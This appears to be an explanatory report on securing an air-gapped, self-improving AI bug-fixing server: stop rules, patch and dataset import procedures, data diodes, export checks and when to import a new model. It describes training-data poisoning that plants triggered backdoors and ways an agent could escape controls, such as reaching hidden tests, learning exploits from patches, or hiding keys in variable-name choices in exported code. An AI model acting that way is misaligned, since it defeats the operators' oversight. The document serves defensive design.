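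| A behavior check gets worse by more than the agreed limit | The change has affected more than bug-fixing skill | Reject the change and look for the cause in the log |
| The agent tries to reach the hidden tests, the log or its own limits | The sandbox or the agent's goal has a serious fault | Stop the loop at once |

A lack of progress is harder to recognize. Suppose that one candidate in five is better and the held-out test detects 80% of those. Five failures in a row would happen 42% of the time, so they are weak evidence that the loop has run out of useful ideas. Eighteen in a row would happen only 4% of the time, but at three days per test, they would take almost two months. A fixed budget is more practical. The company could give the loop six weeks to produce one version that passes every step, then stop it and use the accelerators for repairing bugs.

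The loop should also stop when nobody has time to supervise it. If the programmer who approves changes is away or has fallen behind on reading transcripts, the current version of the agent can keep fixing bugs, and the candidates can wait.

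## Moving updates in and results out

The server will sometimes need things it can't make itself, such as security patches, and the agent's bug fixes are useless until someone carries them out of the room. Each transfer crosses the air gap, and attackers have exploited such transfers before.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. The security company ESET later reviewed 15 years of malware built for isolated networks. According to SecurityWeek, all 17 sets of tools in the review used USB drives and targeted Windows. Most relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, a Windows feature that can start a program when someone inserts a drive. USBStealer may be the first such tool. SecurityWeek dates it to 2005, nine years before anyone described it publicly.

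All 17 sets of tools were used for spying, including Stuxnet, which also collected information about engineering projects on the machines it infected. A drive that travels back and forth can carry malware in and stolen files out. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how the GoldenJackal group stole data from governments' isolated systems this way at least three times. Special hardware doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers target that too. Unit 42's *Tick Group Weaponized Secure USB Drives to Target Air-Gapped Critical Systems* reports an attack using a secure drive made by a South Korean defense company. Isolated machines can also leak signals through physical emissions such as radio waves, sound and light.

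The bug-fixing server runs Linux, but that offers only limited reassurance. ESET could review only the attacks that somebody had discovered, and the attackers presumably targeted Windows because their victims used it.

### Bringing in a patch and a dataset

Suppose the developers of vLLM, the program that serves the agent's model, fix a flaw that lets a specially written request run commands on the server. The company also wants to train its agent on 50,000 bug fixes from open-source projects. The vLLM patch and the training data both go through a staging machine, where staff check incoming material. This separate computer is outside the locked room and holds none of the company's code.

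1. An employee writes a request that explains what the server needs and why. The agent uses vLLM all day, so the patch is urgent. The dataset can wait.
2. The operator downloads both from their original publishers, then disconnects the staging machine from the internet.
3. The operator records the source, date and exact version of each file.
4. The operator checks the publisher's digital signature, which confirms who released the file, and its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they do. Many datasets come with only a hash.
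5. The operator runs a malware scan and quarantines anything that fails until a person has reviewed it.
6. A programmer reads the code that the patch changes and a random sample of the dataset.
7. The operator copies the files to a drive, carries it into the room and plugs it into a laptop that never leaves. The laptop calculates the hashes again, and the operator compares them with a printed list.
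8. The operators try both files on copies of the system. They run the patched vLLM on one accelerator with a few dozen bugs, then train a small adapter on the dataset and test it.
9. The operators save the current version of the system, install the patch, add the dataset to the training data and log the transfer.

The signature check comes before the scan because a malicious file can attack the program that opens it. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) gives examples such as compressed files that exhaust a machine's resources when unpacked. In its design for an isolated AI terminal, the software rejects data without a valid signature before processing it. Signatures also have to be checked before the transfer because, GitLab warns, two common tools for copying container images don't copy the signatures.

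vLLM's 9 GiB container image is hard to scan. OPSWAT, which sells security software, counts container archives among the formats that traditional tools find difficult or impossible to inspect. It says many organizations open such files in a separate, isolated area. The staging machine can serve this purpose if the operator erases it afterward. Comparing the new image with the previous one also helps, because a small patch should change only a few files.

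Attackers can reach the staging machine more easily than any other part of this arrangement. If they control it, they can alter a file and display a matching hash, so the printed list should come from a different computer.

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) recommends that an organization buy its own drives and treat all others as untrusted. The organization should also label each drive with its purpose and the system it is for, disable autorun and unneeded ports, and scan drives before and after use. *Data transfers* (2025), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, adds that a log should ideally record who authorized each transfer and what moved, where, when, why and how. It also recommends checking at least part of the log every month.

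Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also revised its advice on moving data between systems with different levels of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the revised advice describes a transfer as a pipeline of steps that builds confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organizations that expect targeted attacks through previously unknown flaws. A company that doesn't face such attacks can probably manage with the nine steps and ordinary hardware.

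### Screening text that can poison a model

Poisoned training examples can pass the malware scan because they may be ordinary text, and a small number can be enough to affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document had a normal beginning, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so a large amount of clean text did not prevent the attack.

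Fine-tuning, which is closer to what the server does, followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests if they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier studies in which tens of poisoned examples were enough.

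These results don't show how many examples an attacker would need to make the agent write insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, which is much simpler than stealing data, and that the models were far smaller than the leading ones. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors survive the usual safety training. An attack on the agent might therefore need more examples, but the company has no basis for assuming it would need thousands.

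Reading a sample helps more with a small dataset than with a large one. If 100 of the 50,000 bug fixes are poisoned, a programmer who reads 500 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and reading about 1,500 raises the chance to 95%. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million web pages, reading 1,500 pages gives a chance of only 0.4%. The programmer also has to recognize the poison, which may look like a slightly careless bug fix. Testing the trained model may not reveal a backdoor, because the model can behave normally until it encounters the trigger.

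Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem. Their SL5 draft calls for screening everything a model might take in, including test questions, images and configuration files. They warn that malicious text may also target a model that reviews code, so a second model can't be relied on to do the screening. The draft also requires operators to record which version of the detection software checked each file, so they can rescan old data when detection improves.

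The company can avoid part of the problem by importing the bugs without their fixes. The agent then writes its own fixes and the verifier checks them, so an imported poisoned fix never becomes a training example. A bug report could still contain instructions meant to mislead the agent, so the agent should work on imported bugs in a sandbox without access to the company's code.

The operators should label each imported example with its source, just as they label each transcript with the model version that produced it. If a source turns out to be poisoned, they can then remove its examples and retrain from the original base model. Any poisoned examples left in the old data could affect every new adapter.

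### Carrying a drive or installing a data diode

A company that often imports data may want a data diode instead of drives. A typical diode sends light through an optical fiber that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so a software fault cannot reverse the flow. But most network connections need replies. Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* explains that the sending side ends the ordinary connection and passes on only the contents, and the receiving side starts a new one. This also protects against attacks hidden in the addressing information around the data.

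The receiver can't request missing pieces, so the sender has to add error-correcting data or transmit files more than once. Someone in the room still has to compare the hashes.

| | Removable drive | Inward data diode |
|---|---|---|
| Time to move 1 TB | About 67 minutes of copying at 500 MB per second, plus the walk | 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second |
| What it prevents | Transfers that nobody carries out by hand | Replies and stolen data leaving over the link |
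| What can still cross | Malware going in, and data going out if the drive leaves the room | Malware going in |

For a single server, keeping incoming and outgoing data separate matters more than transfer speed, because checking the files takes much longer than moving them. *Diodes* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes that a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to get in and to take data out. The operators can get a similar benefit from drives if incoming drives never leave the room and only new, blank drives carry results out.

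NCSC (2026) guidance on connecting industrial systems stresses that a diode ensures only the direction of data flow. When untrusted data is going to a more trusted system, NCSC recommends that hardware check the data's structure before complex software opens it. It also advises against using two diodes, one in each direction, with software on the trusted side to process incoming data, because this restores two-way communication and makes the software a target. GCSB recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change can indicate an attack.

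People sometimes call a system with a diode air-gapped. Srinivasan and Vasu use the term for a terminal that receives signed data through a diode or by broadcast. They argue that no remote attacker can reach it over a network, but they assume that the attacker cannot sign data, and they treat a compromised sender as a separate supply-chain problem. (They have also filed a provisional patent application for parts of the design.)

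An automated diode doesn't meet Shirey's definition of an air gap. If an operator had to approve each file, a person would again control the transfers, but the physical connection would remain.

Nexor's *Importing Patches to a Secure Network* describes a British government agency that imports patches through a diode, and calls air gaps labor-intensive and prone to poor practice. Nexor sells diodes, but its criticism is plausible for an organization that moves files every day, since tired staff skip steps. The bug-fixing company will probably make only a few dozen transfers a year, so drives are good enough.

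### Patching software that the system has rewritten

Suppliers write patches for the software they released, but a self-improving system may have changed its copy. RAND's design for secure inference centers mostly avoids this problem by keeping the software fixed. On the bug-fixing server, suppose that the improvement loop has replaced part of vLLM's request handling with faster code. When the security patch arrives, several things could go wrong:

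- The patch and the loop have changed the same lines, so the merging tool reports a conflict and stops.
- The patch repairs a function that the faster code no longer uses. The merge succeeds and vLLM displays the new version number, but the flaw is still there.
- The patch removes the flaw but changes something the faster code relies on, so some requests fail.

The second case is the most dangerous because it looks like success. A scanner that checks only version numbers and a test suite that checks only ordinary requests would both miss it.

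The operators can prevent most of these problems by keeping an untouched copy of the supplier's code and storing each of the loop's changes as a separate edit. They can then handle a patch as follows:

1. Apply the patch to the untouched copy.
2. Reapply the loop's edits one at a time, running the tests after each.
3. Leave out any edit that no longer fits or fails a test.
4. Send the finished version a request that exploited the old flaw, and confirm that it no longer works.

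If a patch is urgent, the operators can install the supplier's patched version the same day without merging in the loop's edits, and restore those edits later. If the loop had made serving 1.2 times as fast, going without its edits for a week would lose about 21 hours of the accelerators' time. That time is worth losing to close a flaw that the agent could use to take over the server.

Pinned interfaces reduce conflicts. A pinned interface is a fixed description of what two components exchange, such as the format of the harness's requests to vLLM. The loop may rewrite the code on either side but not the format, so a patch to one side is less likely to break the other.

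Pinning exact versions also helps. Each release of GitLab's software requires a particular version of the container that runs its agents, and the newest container is often too new for the installed release. Operators who download the newest one may carry in the wrong file and have to repeat the process. The model's weights can stay the same when GitLab's software changes.

The loop should not be allowed to change the operating system, the sandbox or the programs that check imports, and the same goes for the graders and the log. The supplier's patches will then apply without merging. An unpatched flaw could do the most harm in these components, so keeping them easy to patch justifies giving up a little speed.

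A patch can also affect the agent's scores without breaking anything. If a new version of a tool words its error messages differently, an agent trained on the old messages may misread them. After each significant patch, the operators should retest the current agent and compare later candidates with the new score. Otherwise, they might attribute a drop or gain caused by the patch to the next candidate. They can accept a small drop to fix a serious flaw, as long as the behavior checks still pass.

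### How often to import updates

A machine that rarely receives updates is left with known flaws unpatched, which NCSC calls "self-established obsolescence" when the organization has chosen not to update. But every import is another chance for something harmful to get in.

On average, a fix waits half the time between imports, which is about six and a half weeks if imports are quarterly and three and a half days if they are weekly. If each import has a 0.1% chance of letting something harmful through, the risk over a year is 0.4% with 4 imports and 5.1% with 52. This comparison understates the relative risk of quarterly imports, because risk depends more on what is imported than on how often, and a quarterly drive may contain hundreds of new packages while a weekly one may contain a single patch.

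New packages and datasets can therefore wait for the quarterly import, but a security patch should go in within days if the agent or an imported file could exploit the flaw it fixes. Such flaws include a Linux flaw that gives an ordinary program full control of the machine and a flaw in the software that opens imported files. Patches for flaws that only a remote user could exploit can usually wait for the next scheduled import.

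The patch can also help an attacker, because comparing the old and new code reveals the flaw. An agent that read the patch before the operators installed it could learn how to attack the server. The operators should keep the drive locked away until they are ready to test and install the patch, and keep security bulletins out of the agent's reference library.

### Checking what leaves the room

The company wants to export the agent's bug fixes and a short performance report from the server regularly, but keep its code, passwords and adapters inside. Limiting the amount of outgoing data protects large files well but small ones hardly at all. The table shows how long various items would take to leave over a link that carries 1 megabit (125,000 bytes) per second.

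| Item | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.0003 seconds |
| A page of passwords | 2 KB | 0.016 seconds |
| A week's bug fixes | 2.5 MB | 20 seconds |
| An adapter | 200 MB | 27 minutes |
| Qwen3.8-27B's weights at 16 bits | 55 GB | 5 days |
| A very large model's weights | 1 TB | 93 days |

The calculation for the last row is 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds. The SL5 draft uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold protected weights, so the limit works even if nobody notices a theft attempt. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that relying on this limit assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That assumption is reasonable for a terabyte of weights but not for an adapter.

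On the bug-fixing server, where results leave on drives, the equivalent is a size limit. If the operators export at most 5 MB a week, exporting a 200 MB adapter would take at least 40 weeks. But a single export could hold more than 100,000 encryption keys.

Small secrets are also easy to hide. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, and that controls on complex files can only reduce how much gets through. A programmer can often choose between two equally good variable names or two ways to order a pair of functions. Each choice can carry one bit, so 256 of them spread over a few bug fixes could encode an encryption key.

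The agent would need a reason to do this, and someone outside would have to decode the result. The directorate describes a similar attack, in which an outsider gets malicious software into a protected system to send data back out. Poisoned training data could in principle do the same here, particularly if the company publishes its bug fixes where an attacker can read them. Nobody has shown that a few hundred poisoned examples can teach a model something so complicated. The simplest protection is to replace all real passwords and keys with fake ones before loading the repositories. If one of the fakes turns up in an export, the operators know that something is wrong.

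Narrow formats leave less room for hidden data. A weekly report of ten whole-number scores between 0 and 1,000 can carry at most about 100 bits, and the agent has little control over the scores if the separate test computer calculates them. A free-text summary of the same results could hide far more.

Bug fixes can't be restricted that tightly, but the export program can limit them to text changes in named repositories, reject attached files, remove unnecessary comments and apply the company's standard code formatting. This prevents the system from hiding information in places such as spacing, but it could still hide information in its choice of variable names. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's private reasoning before its output leaves an enclave. The company can do the same by keeping full transcripts in the room.

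A programmer then reads every change. The Australian Signals Directorate requires that a trusted reviewer approve and digitally sign each export from secret government systems, and that the signature be checked and the data searched for keywords before it leaves. The company can easily adopt the same rule. The reviewer signs the approved files on a machine that the agent can't access, and the export program rejects any file without a valid signature, so the agent can't swap in a different file after the review.

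An adapter consists of millions of numbers, so a reviewer can't judge it by reading it, as they can a bug fix. It should therefore leave the server only under the two-person rule, and only for a machine that is equally well protected.

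## Choosing between further local improvement and a new imported model

While the bug-fixing system improves on fixed hardware, developers outside keep releasing better models. Sooner or later, a new base model will help the company more than another month of local work. When that happens depends on how fast outside models improve, how much more the local system can improve on its own, and how much of it would still work with the new model.

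### How fast outside models improve

The company can import only open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gaps larger.

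Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, because the model had not changed. The model on the server falls behind in the same way unless local work improves it.

Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 2026, which corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

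Open models also look better on public tests than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on material that resembles the public tests. The company should therefore trust a new model's results on the company's own hidden bugs over the model's published scores.

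The decision to import depends more on how fast open models improve than on how far they lag behind closed ones. If open models stay about four months behind, they are improving as fast as the closed ones. In Raschka's data, the best closed model's score passed 323 in June and 337 in September, and had reached 368 by December 3.

The server can't benefit from all of this progress, because many of the best open models, such as Kimi K3, are too large for it. The company should track the best model that fits in its accelerators' memory with room left for the agent's work. If models that fit stop improving while larger ones advance, the company may need a new server before importing another model would help.

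Base models appear to be improving faster than before. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, and here the text came from OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

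This pace may not last. Forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration was catching up. The explanation is plausible because the change coincides with the release of one OpenAI model, but gw does not claim to have proved it.

Pretraining loss also misses improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. The server can do reinforcement learning, though on a far smaller scale than OpenAI. It can't pretrain a competitive base model, so it can benefit from better pretraining only through an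 imported model.

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits could delay better base models and keep local improvement worthwhile for longer. But Lorica, summarizing Anthropic's position, notes that companies might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

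### How far software can improve on fixed hardware

Local improvement would compete better with importing a new model if each gain made the next one easier. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, think this could happen at an AI company even with fixed hardware, because better software would let the same accelerators do more research, leading to still better software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their scenario begins once AI can replace every researcher at the company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast.

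A simple version of their model has one main number, *r*. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. The AI does the research, so when efficiency doubles, the effort per month doubles too. The next doubling of efficiency requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but the effort arrives twice as fast. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

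times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down.

Davidson and Houlden use a more general formula, 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *p* is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labor doubles. The simple version assumes *p* is 1, so twice the labor means twice the pace. Their median estimate is 0.3, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and because progress also depends on computing for experiments. The table starts from a doubling time of 8 months, near Epoch AI's estimate for recent gains in training efficiency.

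| Time for each doubling, in months | *r* = 0.7, *p* = 1 | *r* = 1.2, *p* = 1 | *r* = 0.7, *p* = 0.3 | *r* = 1.2, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 10.8 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Third | 14.5 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Fourth | 19.5 | 5.7 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| **Total** | **52.8** | **27.1** | **36.8** | **30.4** |

With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about six years. That is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden gradually lower *r* as software approaches its limits. With *p* at 0.3, the choice of *r* changes the time four doublings take by only about six months. A company that expects to replace its model within a year or two should therefore care more about how long the first doubling takes than about whether progress eventually speeds up.

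Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4, from research on computer vision. They raised it to 4 to account for better capabilities and improvements made after pretraining. They then lowered it to 1.7 because experiment compute and hardware scale would stay fixed, and to 1.2 because improvements get harder to find. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Each adjustment involves a good deal of judgment, and together they matter much more than the difference between 1.2 and 1.

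The main objection is that experiments need computing, and more research labor can't fully replace it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out one form of this argument. Suppose that labor *L* and computing *C* both start at 1, have equal weight, and determine the pace of research as follows:

pace = (½*L*^(−0.2) + ½*C*^(−0.2))^(−5).

If *C* stays at 1, even infinite research labor *L* could not raise the pace above (½)^(−5), or 32 times what it was. Davidson and Houlden's formula has no such ceiling, because it lets labor substitute for computing more easily. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argues that if labor and computing complement each other this way, a shortage of computing would eventually stop any acceleration. It acknowledges, however, that there is no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other.

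There is some historical support for the objection. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest algorithmic advances, and couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, links to this work and to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* as sources of the argument that this need for compute makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

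Davidson's reply, published in late November, accepts that such algorithms lower *r* but argues that the effect is probably small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations and its successor, a year later, with 3 × 10^25. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the successor, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. Part of this gain exists only because the second model used more computing. With the original 10^25 operations, the new methods might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, in which case little of the measured gain comes from growth in computing. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. A year earlier, an essay by Ho and Whitfill, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, had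 similarly complained that the debate rests on unreliable data and needs experiments.

### What changes on a single server

The objection about computing is much stronger for one server than for an AI company. The 8-month doubling time comes from a field of researchers whose computing power grew every year. If the server's first doubling took 24 months instead of 8, every later doubling would also take three times as long. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 1, four doublings would take almost seven years.

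The system also uses the same eight accelerators for research and experiments, so running more copies of the model to think of ideas leaves less capacity to test them. The model may not be a good researcher, either. Qwen3.8-27B achieved no overall gain when it tried to improve itself, and faster software would only have let it make the same mistakes more often.

The server's experiments have to be small. Splitting its yearly budget of about 10^23 operations among 100 training experiments would give each one 10^21. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a design that uses only part of a model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The smaller gain could easily look like noise. Missing it would do little harm if the server only ever trained small models, but it would leave the system with fewer improvements to find.

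Small experiments can still be productive. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, the same accelerators used in the example server. Contestants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. But they could study one another's code and new research from anywhere, while a closed system would have only its stored papers and its own ideas.

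Limited data is another constraint. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, partly because software progress consists of learning more from less data. It also assumes that AI will have some real-world tasks to check its progress against. On the server, those tasks are the company's bugs, which cover a narrow range.

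Even if the server matched the most favorable column of the table, outside developers would improve faster, because they add hardware as well as improving software. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, which combines the two, grows about tenfold a year. In the 27 months the server would need for four doublings, or a 16-fold gain, outside developers would gain about 180-fold.

Most of the server's gain in training efficiency would also be hard to use. With a 16-fold improvement, the server could do in a year what would take about 1.6 × 10^24 operations with today's methods, only about twice what it took to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. The company should instead focus its local effort on work that nobody outside will do for it, such as fitting the harness to its repositories and teaching the model its programming conventions.

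### What survives a change of base model

Much of that local work is still useful after the company imports a new model.

| Part of the system | What happens to it | What the operators need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and bugs | They carry over | Score the new model on them |
| Code, packages and manuals | They carry over | Nothing, apart from normal updates |
| Tools that the agent wrote | Most carry over | Check that the new model uses them correctly |
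| Harness | Much of it carries over | Adjust the prompts and retest old workarounds |
| Old transcripts | Some remain useful | Convert their format and prefer new successes |
| Adapters | They generally stop working | Train new ones |
| Serving and training code | Some of it carries over | Retest and time it with the new model |
| Results of behavior checks | They no longer apply | Run all the checks again |

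An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. An adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix won't fit a new model whose matrix is 5,120 by 5,120. The old adapter may fit a new release of the same size, but the new weights are different, so the correction may not help or may make the model worse.

The system can usually replace an adapter in a few days, because it still has the bugs and verifiers. If the agent runs a bug's tests after each of five file changes, the server can test about 800 attempts a day. Eight attempts at each of 200 practice bugs then take about two days, and training on the successful ones takes less than an hour. Fresh transcripts are worth the wait because, if the new model is better than the old one, training it on the old one's transcripts could teach it worse habits.

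The harness needs closer review because some of its edits may compensate for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have. Suppose the old model often lost track of long tasks, so the loop made the agent restate its plan after every file change. A better model might not need this, and the extra text would waste time and memory. The new model may also use a different format for tool requests, and the mismatch could make it fail many tasks that it is able to do. The operators should fix the format first, then remove old workarounds one at a time and check whether the score changes.

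### The Defense Department's move away from Claude

The US Defense Department's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long replacing a model can take in a large organization. In February, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The department was disputing Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), a senior official called competing models "just behind" for specialized government uses, which would complicate an abrupt switch.

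On February 27 the department gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a March 6 memo allowed 180 days, until September 2, and that a second memo, stamped April 2, also allowed 180 days. If the second period is counted from April 2, the deadline would be September 29.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10. He also said that the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Most of the migration therefore took about six and a half months, even with a national security order behind it. Michael had said earlier that the department was already adopting other companies' models, so it also had a head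 start (MeriTalk, *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*).

Retraining staff can take longer than replacing the software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining staff who had learned to rely on Claude would take much longer than removing it. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he was a party to the dispute and gave no test results.

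Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on a lack of tools in the department's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. A company that imports a better model but loses its tools could have a similar problem.

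The bug-fixing company has one server and a handful of users, so it should need weeks rather than months. Unlike the department, it can also keep the old model running until the new one is ready. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. The company can avoid this mistake by occasionally testing its harness with a second model, even if it has no plans to switch.

### A rule for deciding

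The company could look for a new model every quarter, before its scheduled import. Staff outside the air gap can first test candidates on public bugs, using a copy of the harness that a reviewer has approved for export. A model that doesn't clearly beat the current base model on those bugs is probably not worth importing.

If a candidate passes, the operators bring it in and run three systems on the held-out bugs:

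- the current model with its adapter and harness
- the new model with the old harness
- the new model with an adapted harness

The new model may score badly with the old harness because of a mismatch that takes an afternoon to fix. Results with the adapted harness better represent the system the company would actually use. The operators should adapt the harness using development bugs, so that the held-out bugs stay unseen. They should also leave out bugs with public fixes, since the new model may have learned the answers in training. At 800 attempts a day, giving each of the three systems four attempts at each of 300 bugs takes about four and a half days.

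The new model is at a disadvantage because it starts without an adapter. If it wins anyway, the company can decide without training one. If it narrowly loses, the operators can train a small adapter and test again.

The company then has to weigh the gain against the cost of switching. Suppose that the current system repairs a share *a* of bugs and the new one repairs a share *b*. The company expects to use the new model for *T* days, counting from the start of the switch, and the server loses *D* days of normal work to testing, transfer and retraining. Switching leads to more repairs if

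*b* × (*T* − *D*) > *a* × *T*.

If the current system repairs 49% of bugs, the switch takes 12 days, and the company expects to keep the new model for 180 days, *b* must exceed 52.5%. A new model that repairs 46% with the old harness and 55% with the adapted one would be worth importing. If an even better model were likely to replace it after 60 days, *b* would have to exceed 61%, so the company should wait.

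This calculation assumes that further local work would help both models equally. If the loop is still improving the current system quickly, the company should raise *a* to the average it expects over the period. Local gains often level off, so it should do this only if recent gains have held up on the hidden bugs. The formula also leaves out staff time. If the switch would take the only qualified employee away from reviewing patches for a month, a gain of a few points may not be worth it.

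The company may have reason to switch regardless of the score, if it discovers a backdoor in its base model or if the model's knowledge is too old for the company's current software. It may also have reason to refuse a new model that scores well, if the model fails the behavior checks or might be better at attacking the server. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. The operators should therefore install any outstanding security patches before they start a more capable model, and keep the complete old system on disk in case they need to go back.
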